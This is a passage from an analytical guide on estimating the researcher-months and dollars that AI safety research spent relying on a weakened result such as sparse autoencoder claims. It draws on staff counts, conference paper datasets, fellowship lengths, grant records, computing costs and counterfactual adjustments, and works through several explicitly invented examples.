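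The reading is better evidence, but a sample of 100 is small. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 38 to 114, which barely includes the formula's estimate.

| Input to the biomedical model | What to use for one AI safety result |
|---|---|
| 11% chance of unreliability | The grade of each claim |
| Citations over 15 years | Citing works that began during the exposure window, including posts and software |
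| Major and very major shares | The share of citing works that relied on the weakened claim |
| Weights of 25% and 85% | The share of each work that relied on it |
| Fall of 10%, later 35% | Nothing for gross exposure; a range from 0 to 35% when estimating what an earlier check would have saved |
| $300,000 per paper | Researcher-months and prices from AI safety |

The grade has to come first because the survey asked about the influence of a whole paper. Without the grade, the formula would count a project that relied only on a claim that still stands, even though a reader would give that project a share of zero.

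The formula is still useful before any reading, because it takes a few minutes and indicates whether the likely exposure is nearer 2 papers or 30. An estimator who has time to read only part of the list can also check the sample's estimate against the formula's, and should look for the reason if they differ by much more than sampling error allows.

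## Counting researcher-months from public data

To turn paper-equivalents into researcher-months, the estimator has to know how long an average paper takes. This is the bottom-up route:

researcher-months = paper-equivalents × months per paper + months on posts, software and unpublished projects

The top-down route starts from the number of people in the field:

researcher-months = staff × share working on the topic × share of their work that relied on the claim × months in the exposure window

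It is worth doing both a citation search and a staff count, because each covers work the other misses. The staff count includes people who worked on abandoned projects, which a citation search cannot find. The citation search can find papers from university groups that are left out of the staff count because they never describe their work as AI safety.

### Counting staff

The most detailed public count appears to be Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It estimates that 604 full-time equivalents work at 67 active organisations doing technical safety research, and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy. At 12 months each, the technical staff supply 7,248 researcher-months a year.

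McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an "intuitive guess". At the large AI companies he tried to count only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, which gave him 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The last row of his table gives a total of 645, but the rows add up to 629, including 25 people at three organisations that have closed.

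Critics objected that the count covers only people at AI safety organisations, and that many others do the work without using the label. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, said the group had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed in the table. McAleese accepts that people who work on safety part-time could add a lot to the total. Another reader noticed that his new figures for past years were all higher than his old ones, and inferred that the true current number was probably 50 to 100% higher than his estimate, which would put it between about 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed his method, so the revisions may not imply such a large undercount.

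McAleese's change of method affects estimates for any exposure window before 2025, because he now assumes that each organisation has always had its present number of staff. His graph therefore shows 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from 2010 onwards. An estimator can instead work backwards from his 2025 total of 604. His fitted growth rate of 21% a year gives about 500 for 2024, while the growth rate implied by his earlier estimate of 300 for 2022 gives about 480. Both figures will be too low if 604 is an undercount.

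Nobody appears to have published a full update for 2026, but a Mint column from March offers a partial one. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported that the data firm Glass.ai had found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese counts 85 at the first three and does not list xAI. Replacing his 85 with 373 would raise his total by 48%, to 892.

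Glass.ai used a wider definition. It searched public profiles for anyone who might work on making AI safe to use, including temporary fellows and people who report security bugs for rewards. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic still told Mint that the estimates were too low, but would not supply their own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its staff materially understated the number of people working to reduce risks from advanced AI.

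Fellows are a larger gap in the count. McAleese lists 20 FTEs for MATS, which presumably means its permanent staff, since a single cohort has about 100 fellows. By one unpublished count, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If each contributes one to three months of full-time work, they add 2,000 to 7,500 researcher-months. The top of that range is more than the 604 staff contribute in a year.

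Counting authors instead would produce a much bigger number. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found 20,690 authors on 6,442 papers about AI safety or ethics. Converting that count into FTEs would require knowing how much time each author spent, and many may have spent a few weeks on one paper.

### Counting papers

A public dataset released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. These are the three largest machine learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers in the safety class and sorted them into 17 topics. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers.

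| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

The compilers also searched the full text of about 2,300 of the safety papers for the names of safety organisations, fellowships and funders, and had a language model check each match. About 600 papers had a verified link to at least one of these. The compilers think they missed around 10% of affiliations.

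The dataset leaves out preprints, workshop papers, forum posts and rejected papers, which its compilers acknowledge are a large part of safety research. It also covers only three conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analysed 69,290 papers accepted by ten venues between 2020 and 2025, and only 59% came from these three. The boundaries between classes are uncertain too. A paper that uses sparse autoencoders to explain an image classifier could easily be classed under explainability, and a search of only the safety class would miss it.

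For a single result, the dataset is therefore a poor substitute for a citation search. It is more useful for estimating what share of the field worked on a topic, which the top-down route requires. Interpretability accounts for 28% of the safety papers. In McAleese's table, the organisations labelled as interpretability have 122 of the 604 FTEs, or 20%. But he gives each organisation only one label, so all 40 people at Anthropic count towards interpretability, including any who work on something else, and DeepMind's interpretability team counts as miscellaneous. A range of 20 to 28% is reasonable, or 121 to 169 people if his total is right.

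Interpretability is still much broader than any one method, so the estimator can narrow the share further by taking a sample of the 657 papers, or a fellowship's project list, and counting how many used the method during the exposure window. Conference papers come out months after the work, so the sample should include papers published after the window closed.

### Months per paper

Fellowships are the best public evidence of how long a paper takes, because they publish their length and weekly hours. The most direct figure comes from LASR Labs, a full-time programme in London where teams of three or four take a project from research question to submitted paper in 13 weeks. That is 9 to 12 researcher-months per paper, not counting the supervisor's time. Participants in an earlier round spent the first week comparing possible projects, and excluding that week gives about 8 to 11 researcher-months.

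The other programmes publish time per person, which is harder to convert into time per paper. Fellows at MATS work 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks, and some then receive a 6- to 12-month extension. MATS's *Summer 2025* describes a cohort of 98 fellows, and its *Summer 2026* describes one of 120. Fellows in Anthropic's programme work for four months. SPAR, a remote part-time programme, runs for three months and says its projects typically take 5 to 20 hours a week.

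| Programme | Length | Researcher-months |
|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | 9–12 per team, which writes one paper |
| MATS, main phase | 10–12 weeks | 2.3–2.8 per fellow |
| MATS, with extension | A further 6–12 months | 8.3–14.8 per fellow |
| Anthropic | 4 months | 4 per fellow, if full-time |
| SPAR | 3 months | 0.4–1.5 per participant |

Counting projects can make part-time programmes look bigger than they are. SPAR's spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects. For its autumn 2025 round, SPAR expected over 200 participants on about 80 projects, or 2.5 per project. If the spring teams were the same size and each person worked 12.5 hours a week, each project took about 2.3 researcher-months and the whole round about 305. The 120 MATS fellows of summer 2026 contributed about as many researcher-months in their main phase, between 277 and 332. The effort per SPAR project varies widely,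 and an older SPAR page gives a range of 5 to 100 hours a week for a whole team.

One fellowship does not reliably produce one paper. MATS reports over 215 publications in four years, but its summer 2025 and summer 2026 cohorts had 218 fellows, and it ran other cohorts in that time. Some fellows share papers, some have not published yet, and some projects fail. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. Dividing all the fellows' time among the 65% who published gives about six months each, and more for a paper that also had one fellow's worth of help from others.

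The LASR evidence best supports a working figure of 10 researcher-months per paper, with a range of 8 to 12. This figure is for papers by small teams of fairly new researchers. A company paper with 30 authors probably takes many more researcher-months, and a workshop paper or short forum post far fewer, so a list with many of these needs separate figures for them. The LASR figure also covers work only up to submission, so it leaves out any later revisions. According to Nawab (2026), NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from one LASR cohort, so counting only accepted papers could miss months of finished work.

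Surveys could fill some of these gaps. A 2025 survey of MATS alumni asked its 123 respondents about their publications, but answering was voluntary, and successful alumni were more likely to respond. For a single result, it may be quicker to pick 20 dependent papers, write to each lead author, and ask how many people worked on the paper, for how long, and at what fraction of their time.

### Splitting co-authors' time

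Multiplying the number of authors by the length of a project usually greatly overestimates the research effort. Suppose a paper has six authors and took four months. Two authors worked on it full time, two gave it a quarter of their time, and two supervisors met the others for an hour a week. The full-time authors spent 8 researcher-months in total, the part-time authors spent 2, and the supervisors spent about 0.2. The total is 10.2, while treating all six authors as full-time would give 24.

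The supervisors' share in this example is realistic for a fellowship. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. SPAR mentors commit 2 to 10 hours a week, or 5 to 25% of a full-time job, though they may divide that time among several people.

Many papers include a contribution statement, which says who designed the study, ran the experiments and wrote the text. These statements rarely give hours, but they help the estimator tell full-time authors from advisers. Where a paper has no statement, a reasonable default is to treat the first one or two authors as full-time, the last author as a supervisor and everyone in between as quarter-time. This default fails for papers that list authors alphabetically.

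The code repository can help estimate how long a project lasted. The first commit (the first saved change to the code) gives an approximate start date, and the preprint gives an end date. If these are five months apart and two people worked at 80% of full time, the project took 8 researcher-months. The interval misses any reading and planning before the first commit, and it includes weeks when everyone was busy with something else. Some teams also copy finished code into a new repository just before publication, so the first commit may be only days older than the preprint. An estimator should discard those cases.

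Adding up each person's months for a year can also catch double counting, since nobody can supply more than 12 researcher-months in a year. If a supervisor appears on 12 papers in one year and the estimator has assigned four months to each, the total of 48 is impossible. This is a risk in AI safety because a few senior people advise many projects. Neel Nanda, for instance, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows.

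Counting every paper that an organisation's staff co-wrote can overstate its research effort. Google DeepMind staff co-wrote 107 of the safety papers in the conference dataset, but the compilers judged that DeepMind led only 42 of them. Assigning all the time spent on the 107 papers to DeepMind would credit it with work done mostly by university students and fellows.

### Comparing the two routes

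The paper count and the staff count can agree by accident. At 10 months each, the 744 safety papers of 2025 took 7,440 researcher-months, within 3% of the 7,248 from McAleese's staff count. But only about 26% of the safety papers have a verified link to a safety organisation or funder. If that share held in 2025, people connected with the organisations wrote about 190 of the papers, which took 1,900 months. The staff must then have spent most of their time on work that does not appear at the three conferences, such as preprints, posts, software, management and failed projects.

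The other 550 or so papers took about 5,500 researcher-months, and people outside the staff count wrote most of them. Adding those months to the 7,248 gives about 12,750, or 1,060 people working full-time for a year. This total is 76% above McAleese's and within the range of undercounting his reader suggested. The estimate assumes that McAleese's definition of safety matches the language model's, and that the people outside the staff count produced only these papers.

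The invented deception detector shows how to compare the routes for one result. Reading a sample of the citing papers gave 76 paper-equivalents. If all of that work began during the 14-month exposure window, the bottom-up estimate is 760 researcher-months, at 10 researcher-months per paper.

For the top-down estimate, suppose safety organisations had an average of 500 technical staff during the 14-month window. Their project lists suggest that 30 of them worked on detecting deception, and interviews suggest that 70% of this work relied on the detector. The estimate is then 30 × 14 × 0.7, or 294 researcher-months, well under half of 760.

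1. Compare the same people. The authors' affiliations show that only a quarter of the dependent work, 19 paper-equivalents, came from organisations in the staff count. That is 190 months. The other 570 came from universities, companies and fellows whom the top-down route never covered.
2. Look for missing work. The bottom-up figure for the organisations is now 190, against 294 from the staff count. The citation search covered only papers, so the estimator checks the same organisations' posts and code, and finds forum projects that took 35 months and a software library that took 20. The figure rises to 245.
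3. Explain the rest, or leave it in the range. The remaining 49 months may be abandoned projects. But if 25 people had worked on the topic instead of 30, the top-down answer would also be 245. Since either explanation would do, the 49 months belong only in the high estimate.

The central estimate is 815 researcher-months, which is the original 760 plus 55 for posts and software. Adding the last 49 gives 864. It would be a mistake to average 760 and 294, because they cover different groups of people, or to add them, because that would count the organisations' papers twice.

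The comparison cannot remove the sampling error in the number of dependent papers. Even if 10 months per paper is exact, the earlier range of 38 to 114 paper-equivalents gives a total of 435 to 1,244 months. Most of that uncertainty concerns people outside the organisations, for whom there is no staff count to check against. These people probably also wrote posts and worked on projects they later abandoned, so the central estimate may be a little low.

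### When AI agents do part of the work

AI agents now write code, run experiments and read papers for researchers, so a project may need fewer months of human work and more computing. For example, a language model did most of the reading for the conference dataset, though the compilers still had to design and check the classification. At two minutes per abstract, a person would have needed about 1,860 hours, or nearly 11 researcher-months, to read all 55,794 abstracts.

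Fellowship budgets also show how much computing a project can now use. MATS offered each fellow in its autumn 2026 cohort $8,000 a month for computing, which was more than the stipend. Anthropic's fellows receive about $15,000 a month for computing. These budgets cover both ordinary experiments and agents, and the programmes do not publish how much goes to each.

A researcher-month should still mean a month of a person's time. Converting an AI agent's work into human months would require guessing how long a person would have taken, and that guess would change with every new model. It is simpler to count human months and computing separately and add them only in dollars. Suppose a project took 10 researcher-months and $5,000 of computing in 2024, and a similar one takes 6 researcher-months and $30,000 of computing in 2026. At an illustrative $10,000 per researcher-month, the total cost falls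 from $105,000 to $90,000. Human time falls by 40% but cost by only 14%, so an estimate in researcher-months alone would overstate the savings.

The top-down route still works when researchers use agents, because a person employed for a year supplies 12 researcher-months however many papers result. The bottom-up route gives a wrong estimate if the estimator uses an outdated figure for months per paper. In the example just given, using 10 months instead of 6 would overstate human time by two thirds.

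Fellowship lengths will not show that research has become faster, because a 10-week programme lasts 10 weeks even if its fellows finish sooner. They may write a second paper or attempt a harder project. The estimator has to recount each cohort's output or ask authors how long their papers took.

The three conferences had already accepted 999 safety papers in 2026 before NeurIPS, compared with 744 in all of 2025. Faster work could explain some of the increase, but so could new researchers, and paper counts alone can't separate the two. Of the 954 papers from 2026 that the compilers could read in full, only 150 had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder, a much lower share than in the dataset as a whole.

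Agents also let researchers try something many times with little effort. In the runs that *The Last Human-Written Paper* examined, agents made an average of 105 attempts at each task. A person who launched 100 failed runs on a weakened method might have spent only an afternoon on them, so the loss would appear in the computing bill and hardly at all in researcher-months. Usually only lead authors can say how much of the bill went on such runs.

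Ten months per paper is probably still a fair assumption for a window that closed by mid-2025, as it did for the claim that SAEs detect known concepts better than simple methods. Before using that figure for a result released in 2026, the estimator should ask authors for their researcher-months and computing costs.

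## Pricing grants, fellowships, computing and software

A dollar estimate starts from the researcher-months already counted and adds costs that they leave out:

gross exposure in dollars = researcher-months × price per month + computing + other direct costs

The formula has no term for grants because most grant money pays for things the formula already includes. Suppose a $60,000 grant pays one person for six months. An estimator who prices those months at $10,000 each and then adds the grant gets $120,000 for $60,000 of work. Grant records still show what a researcher-month costs and can reveal projects that a citation search missed.

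### Counting each dollar once

Double counting is easiest to spot when a grant pays a named person's salary. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* describes a September 2023 grant of $116,072 for Sam Marks's postdoctoral position. In 2024, Marks and colleagues released *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which uses SAE features to explain how a model produces a behaviour. The grant may not have paid for that paper, but if it did, an estimate that already includes the cost of Marks's months on the paper should not also include the grant.

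The same money can also appear in several records. Manifund, a website that hosts public grants, lists an $11,000 donation to a project on SAE features and an $11,000 withdrawal by the project. The donor's Manifund account lists the donation again. Adding up all three entries would give a total of $33,000 instead of $11,000.

Grants between funders cause larger errors because the same money can be counted twice. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, many of them to individuals. About 45% of its 2022 funding came from Open Philanthropy, according to the payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Adding Open Philanthropy's grant to LTFF's own grants would therefore count some dollars twice. The safest method is to count money only when it reaches the person or organisation that spends it. 360Giving, a standard for publishing grant data, has a code for grants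 that the recipient intends to pass on, but many AI safety funders publish in their own formats.

### A price for one researcher-month

Several public grants each paid for a stated amount of one person's time. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, $25,000 paid for six months of work by Joseph Bloom, who built SAE software. The other two grants in the table came from the LTFF and are listed in a third-party database, Longterm Wiki, as *6 month salary for further pursuing sparse autoencoders for automatic feature finding* and *6-month salary to build & enhance open-source mechanistic interpretability tooling*.

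| Recipient | Amount | Time | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom, 2023 | $25,000 | 6 months | $4,167 |
| Logan Smith, 2024 | $40,000 | 6 months | $6,667 |
| Bryce Meyer, 2023 | $50,000 | 6 months | $8,333 |

These prices may be too low, because independent researchers often accept less than they could earn elsewhere. In a discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) report, a commenter quoted the fund's rule of thumb of paying roughly 70% of what a grantee could expect to earn in industry. By that rule, someone receiving $8,000 a month could earn about $11,400 in industry. Assuming an employer's taxes, benefits and office space add 30%, the full cost is about $15,000 a month.

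The low price should therefore be what funders paid, and the high price should be what it would cost to employ the same person in industry. The high price is closer to what society gave up, since the researcher could have taken the industry job.

A grant's stated length can also be wrong. The recipient of the $11,000 Manifund grant spent all of it on salary. The project took three months full-time and then five months part-time, well beyond the original plan. Dividing the grant by the three full-time months gives $3,667 a month. If the part-time months were half-time, the project took the equivalent of 5.5 full-time months, and the true figure is $2,000 a month.

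### What the grant databases show

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, publishes the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Some entries combine several similar grants. The funder wrote a page about most grants until mid-2025, so later records usually have less detail. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* puts the AI fund's total at more than 570 grants, which cover policy and training as well as technical research.

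A grant's short purpose line can omit the method. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* records a $499,597 grant from June 2025. Its purpose line mentions only a study of frontier models' behaviour, but according to the full description, the researchers will use SAEs to look for properties of prompts that cause harmful responses. Good Ventures funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended, so the same grant can appear on both websites.

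A search for "sparse autoencoder" would find this grant in full descriptions but not in purpose lines. The grant probably adds nothing to gross exposure, because the project uses SAEs to suggest hypotheses, and the claim that they can do this still holds.

LTFF records are usually more specific. They list the recipient, amount, funding round and purpose, which is typically a short phrase such as "6 month stipend for SAE-circuits". But the public list is incomplete. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, and Bergal and colleagues report that 52 grantees, with grants worth $1.41 million, asked for no public report. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), which covers the next 11 months, leaves out 13 grantees who together received $529,819 and withholds the names of 25 more.

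Third-party copies of these records need checking. Longterm Wiki marks its entry for Logan Smith as confirmed because the name and amount match a row in the fund's data, but the wiki's title is about finding features automatically and the row's is about circuits. Smith may have received one $40,000 grant or two, and only the fund's own list can show which. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* links to the old fund's page. The fund's successor, described in EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000.

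The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants to organisations, mostly funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its records give exact amounts, but the stated purpose is nearly always general support. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a total of $34.33 million. About $9.7 million of this is matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. A low estimate should exclude these pledges unless there is evidence that he paid them.

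SFF also makes early payments, called speculation grants, and counts them towards its final recommendations. In 2025 it recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, which had already been awarded $433,911 in speculation grants. The centre should therefore expect $433,911 in total, and adding the two figures would overstate its funding as $722,911.

Another column names the charity that receives the money, but that charity may only be holding it for someone else. Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, receives $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth as well as $1.31 million for itself. In an earlier round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed grants from a related programme, Lightspeed Grants, alongside its own, so adding that table to Lightspeed's list counts the Lightspeed money twice. SFF's 2026 results are due this autumn, and it expects to distribute $20 million to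 $40 million.

Manifund's records have the most detail, often including a proposal, a budget, comments from the funder and a final report. They also show which costs others paid. In the $11,000 project, the Torr Vision Group, a university group, provided the computing and travel, so the grant understates the project's cost.

Government award databases usually list each award's institution, lead researcher, dates, amount and abstract. The abstract describes what the researchers proposed, so the resulting papers are better evidence of what they did. If an agency and a foundation fund a programme together, both may announce the full total. No grant database covers the research that government institutes do with their own staff, such as the work on model transparency that Bloom now leads at the UK's AI Security Institute.

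### Attributing part of a broad grant

If the estimator has no record of who worked on a project, part of a grant can stand in for the missing months:

amount counted = grant × share of its period inside the exposure window × share of the work that relied on the claim

Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* describes a two-year grant of $1,095,017 for David Bau's research on interpreting language models, without naming a method. If 10 of the 24 months fell inside the window, at most about $456,000 is relevant. If a reading of the group's work from those months showed that 20% of it relied on the weakened claim, the amount would be about $91,000. Without such a reading, the range should run from zero to $456,000, because the word "interpretability" alone doesn't justify a narrower one.

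Some grants cover several activities. The $737,000 grant in Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* pays for research, course materials and a mentorship programme over two years. Staff time is the best basis for dividing it. Splitting it into equal thirds would assign about $246,000 to research, but this is only a placeholder until someone asks the group how its staff divided their time.

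The estimator also needs to know whether a record gives the amount promised or the amount paid. In its guide *Share your grants data*, Candid asks funders to state which amount they are reporting and how long the grant lasts. Many records omit one or both. For general-support grants, it is usually easier to ignore the grant and count the organisation's staff, using the top-down route.

### Fellowship places

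A fellowship programme pays for a stipend, computing, staff and sometimes housing, and its mentors give their time. The MATS computing allowance of $8,000 a month comes to between $18,000 and $22,000 over a main phase of 10 to 12 weeks. The stipend is smaller than the allowance, so the two together cost less than $44,000. Anthropic's computing budget of about $15,000 a month comes to about $60,000 over four months, before any stipend. These figures are upper limits because fellows may not use their whole computing budget, so actual bills are better where fellows can supply them.

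MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour of mentoring a week. Over 12 weeks, that is about 7% of a researcher-month, which costs only about $2,100 if a senior researcher's month costs $30,000. With reading and preparation, mentoring might take three hours a week and cost $6,200.

A fellow's stipend and housing are both pay, so an estimator who has already priced the fellow's months should add only computing, mentoring, office space and programme staff. Dividing the programme's yearly spending by its number of full-time places gives a useful check. That spending already includes money from donors, such as the $289,000 that SFF recommended for MATS in 2025, so adding donations would count them twice.

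The estimate should also include payments from outside the programme. One funder on Manifund gave four MATS scholars $16,047 for extra computing to expand their experiments before a conference deadline. That is about $4,000 each on top of the cost of their places.

### Computing

Most AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which researchers can rent by the hour. The cost is

computing cost = GPU-hours × price per hour × allowance for unreported runs

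Some papers report their GPU-hours, and for others the estimator can work them out from the size of the training run. An SAE that turns a list of d numbers into m features has about 2dm weights. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), or about 12dm operations per token. The language model must also process the text to produce the activations the SAE trains on, which takes about two operations per model parameter for each token.

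Suppose a team trains an SAE with 64,000 features on 8 billion tokens. Each activation comes from a 9-billion-parameter model and contains 4,000 numbers. A GPU performs 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and costs $2 an hour.

1. Training the SAE takes 12 × 4,000 × 64,000 × 8 billion, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is 46 GPU-hours.
2. Running the language model takes 2 × 9 billion × 8 billion, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. That is 267 GPU-hours.
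3. The total is about 312 GPU-hours, or $620.

Producing the activations costs far more than training an SAE on them, so a team that trains 20 SAEs from a single pass through the text spends about $2,350, rather than the $12,500 estimated by treating them as 20 separate projects. These figures exclude storage, which can be a substantial cost when a team saves the activations.

Papers often report only their final runs. If the authors cannot say how much they spent on earlier attempts, the estimator might use the reported cost as the low estimate and five times that cost as the high one. Both choices are assumptions, and the estimator should say so in the estimate. Computing that a university or company provided free still has a cost, which the estimator can reasonably approximate with the rental price.

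Chris Potts's $210,000 to $350,000 for retraining the Gemma Scope SAEs is a replacement cost, so it leaves out DeepMind's earlier experiments.

People who use a collection of SAEs need computing too. Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, a website where researchers can look up SAE features. Its grant request on Manifund, *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, was only for computing. It planned 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, each showing what activates one feature, and had already made about 20%. If we invent a price of a tenth of a cent per dashboard, the remaining 32 million would cost $32,000. At one cent each, also an invented price, they would cost $320,000, about as much as training the SAEs again. Because the total depends so heavily on the unit price, an estimator should ask for the real one.

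### Engineering tools

The cost of a software library is mostly its developers' time. The estimator lists the main contributors from the code repository, counts the months in which each was active, and asks them what share of their time they spent on the library. If one developer worked full time for six months and two others worked one day a week for ten months, the total is 6 + 2 × 10 × 0.2 = 10 researcher-months. Maintenance at half a day a week adds 1.2 researcher-months a year for as long as it continues within the exposure window.

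Counting commits instead would be misleading. One person may save a week's work in a single commit, while another makes ten in an afternoon.

SAELens, a library for training and studying SAEs, shows how incomplete grant records can be. Bloom released it during the six months that Manifund's $25,000 paid for, but he also worked on other projects in that time, including Gemma Scope with DeepMind. The $25,000 therefore overstates the cost of his work on SAELens in those months, and it leaves out everyone else's work. One funder later paid $6,800 towards the library on Manifund. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, a funder explained that one of Decode's main researchers was leaving and that the infrastructure team needed someone else with a research background.

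Neuronpedia's costs are harder to trace. Its first grant was $2,500 for a game, before it became a research tool. Its founder wrote in an early post that he had paid for servers and other bills with personal funds, which no grant database would show. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom later wrote in a separate grant application that projects associated with Bloom, through Decode and Neuronpedia, had received more than $500,000 in the previous 12 months. That total covers several projects, so it cannot be used as the cost of the website.

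Neuronpedia's code and 4 terabytes of data became public on 31 March 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*), only days after DeepMind's team reported its negative results. Work on the tool after that date needs a separate assessment because the site supports more than the weakened claim.

Download counts reflect how much a tool is used but are a poor guide to its cost. A library takes the same effort to write whether 100 people or 100,000 download it, although popular tools cost more to host and support. Automated tests may also inflate the counts by downloading a new copy every time they run. Users' research time is already counted under their own projects, so adding a charge for each download would count it twice.

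### Spending that nobody publishes

The largest gap is probably what the big AI companies spent on salaries and computing. The estimator can get a lower bound from the companies' published papers by counting only the months the authors likely spent on them. For an upper bound, the estimator can assume that everyone on the relevant team worked on the method for the whole window.

An outside headcount can help set the upper bound. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimates that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents work on this family of methods. At $15,000 each per month, they would cost $9 million to $18 million a year. At $50,000, an assumed figure for a well-paid company researcher including overheads, they would cost $30 million to $60 million. The review covers both universities and companies, so neither rate fits everyone. It also lists Heap and Peng, whose work included a critique of SAEs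 and a defence of narrower uses for them. The headcount is therefore an upper limit on dependent work and is most useful for catching an estimate that is far too high.

Anthropic's computing budget for its fellows gives a rough starting point of $180,000 per person a year. A company team training large collections of SAEs could spend far more, so the high estimate should include a separate allowance for such projects, based on the size of the collections.

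Investment announcements are a poor measure of spending. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* says the $50 million will fund both research and a commercial product, but does not divide the money by method. A company may also take years to spend what it has raised, so its staff numbers during the window are better evidence.

Some philanthropic spending is also undisclosed. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* uses Coefficient Giving's public grants because its author does not know how much the non-public ones total. An estimator should list any allowance for undisclosed spending on a separate line so that readers can remove or replace it.

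### An invented ledger

The ledger below covers three pieces of work that relied entirely on the invented deception detector. A postdoctoral researcher has a $100,000 grant, with $70,000 for eight months' salary and $30,000 for computing. A fellow has a three-month place that costs $45,000, including $24,000 for stipend and housing. A software library took six researcher-months and has a $30,000 grant, with $26,000 for salary and $4,000 for hosting. The postdoctoral researcher wrote part of the library, so the first row already includes two of the library's six months.

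| | Grant | Fellowship place | Software library | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months listed | 8 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| Overlapping months removed | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Months to price | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Money listed | $100,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 | $175,000 |
| Pay removed, because the months cover it | −$70,000 | −$24,000 | −$26,000 | −$120,000 |
| Direct costs kept | $30,000 | $21,000 | $4,000 | $55,000 |
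| Total at $8,000 a month | $94,000 | $45,000 | $36,000 | $175,000 |
| Total at $15,000 a month | $150,000 | $66,000 | $64,000 | $280,000 |

Without the two removals, the estimate would be $311,000 at the low price and $430,000 at the high one. With them, the low total matches the $175,000 that funders paid, because the low price of $8,000 a month is the average pay in the ledger ($120,000 for 15 months). When the low price comes from the same grants, a mismatch means the estimator has missed an overlap or removed one twice.

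If a project relied on the claim for only half its work, the estimator halves its direct costs as well as its months.

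## Subtracting what would have happened anyway and what kept its value

The $175,000 and $280,000 in the ledger are gross figures. They overstate the loss because they include work that people would have done anyway and work that kept some of its value. One formula covers the subtractions that reduced 23 researcher-months to 6 in the first invented example:

net loss = G × (1 − a) × (v − r)

G is gross exposure, and a is the share of it that would have gone to the same line of research without the result. Per month of work, v is the value of the best alternative use of the same people's time, and r is the value the dependent work kept. Both are measured relative to a normally productive month, meaning an average month on a project whose findings hold up, so 0.5 means half as useful.

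Suppose G is 1,000 researcher-months, a is 0.4, v is 0.8 and r is 0.5.

1. People would have spent 400 of the months on the same line anyway, which leaves 600.
2. Each of the 600 months produced 0.5 and would have produced 0.8 elsewhere, a loss of 0.3.
3. The net loss is 600 × 0.3, or 180 researcher-months.

At $10,000 a month, that is $1.8 million, compared with a gross figure of $10 million.

The loss becomes a gain when r exceeds v. If r were 0.9, the loss would be 600 × (0.8 − 0.9), or −60, so the field would be 60 months better off than under the alternative. This could happen if a failed method left behind a dataset that many later projects used, or if the alternatives were poor.

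The next table changes one term at a time and keeps the others as in the example.

| Term | Lower value | Net loss | Higher value | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 240 | 0.6 | 120 |
| v | 0.6 | 60 | 1.0 | 300 |
| r | 0.3 | 300 | 0.7 | 60 |

An error of 0.2 in v or r changes the answer twice as much as the same error in a, so v and r are worth more of the estimator's time.

Using averages in the formula can also give the wrong total, so it is safer to apply the formula to each kind of work separately and add up the results. Suppose half of the 1,000 months went on software, with a at 0.7 and r at 0.8, and half on papers, with a at 0.1 and r at 0.2. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.5. With v at 0.8 for both, the loss is zero for software and 500 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 270 months, for papers. Using the averages gives a total of only 180 months.

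### Work that would have happened anyway

The clearest evidence for a high value of a is that another team reported the same finding. The two papers that reported readable SAE features in language models in 2023 came out within about a month of each other. If either team had held its paper back, much of the follow-up would probably have happened anyway.

If a second team would have released the same method six months later, only the follow-up work done after that point could have happened anyway. With a 14-month exposure window and follow-up work spread evenly over it, that is the work of the last eight months. The second discovery therefore supports counting at most 8/14, or 0.57, of the follow-up work as work that would have happened anyway.

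Parallel discovery matters when an author or funder wants to know what difference one publication made, but not when estimating what the field would have saved if nobody had believed the claim, because another team publishing the same claim would have spread the same mistake.

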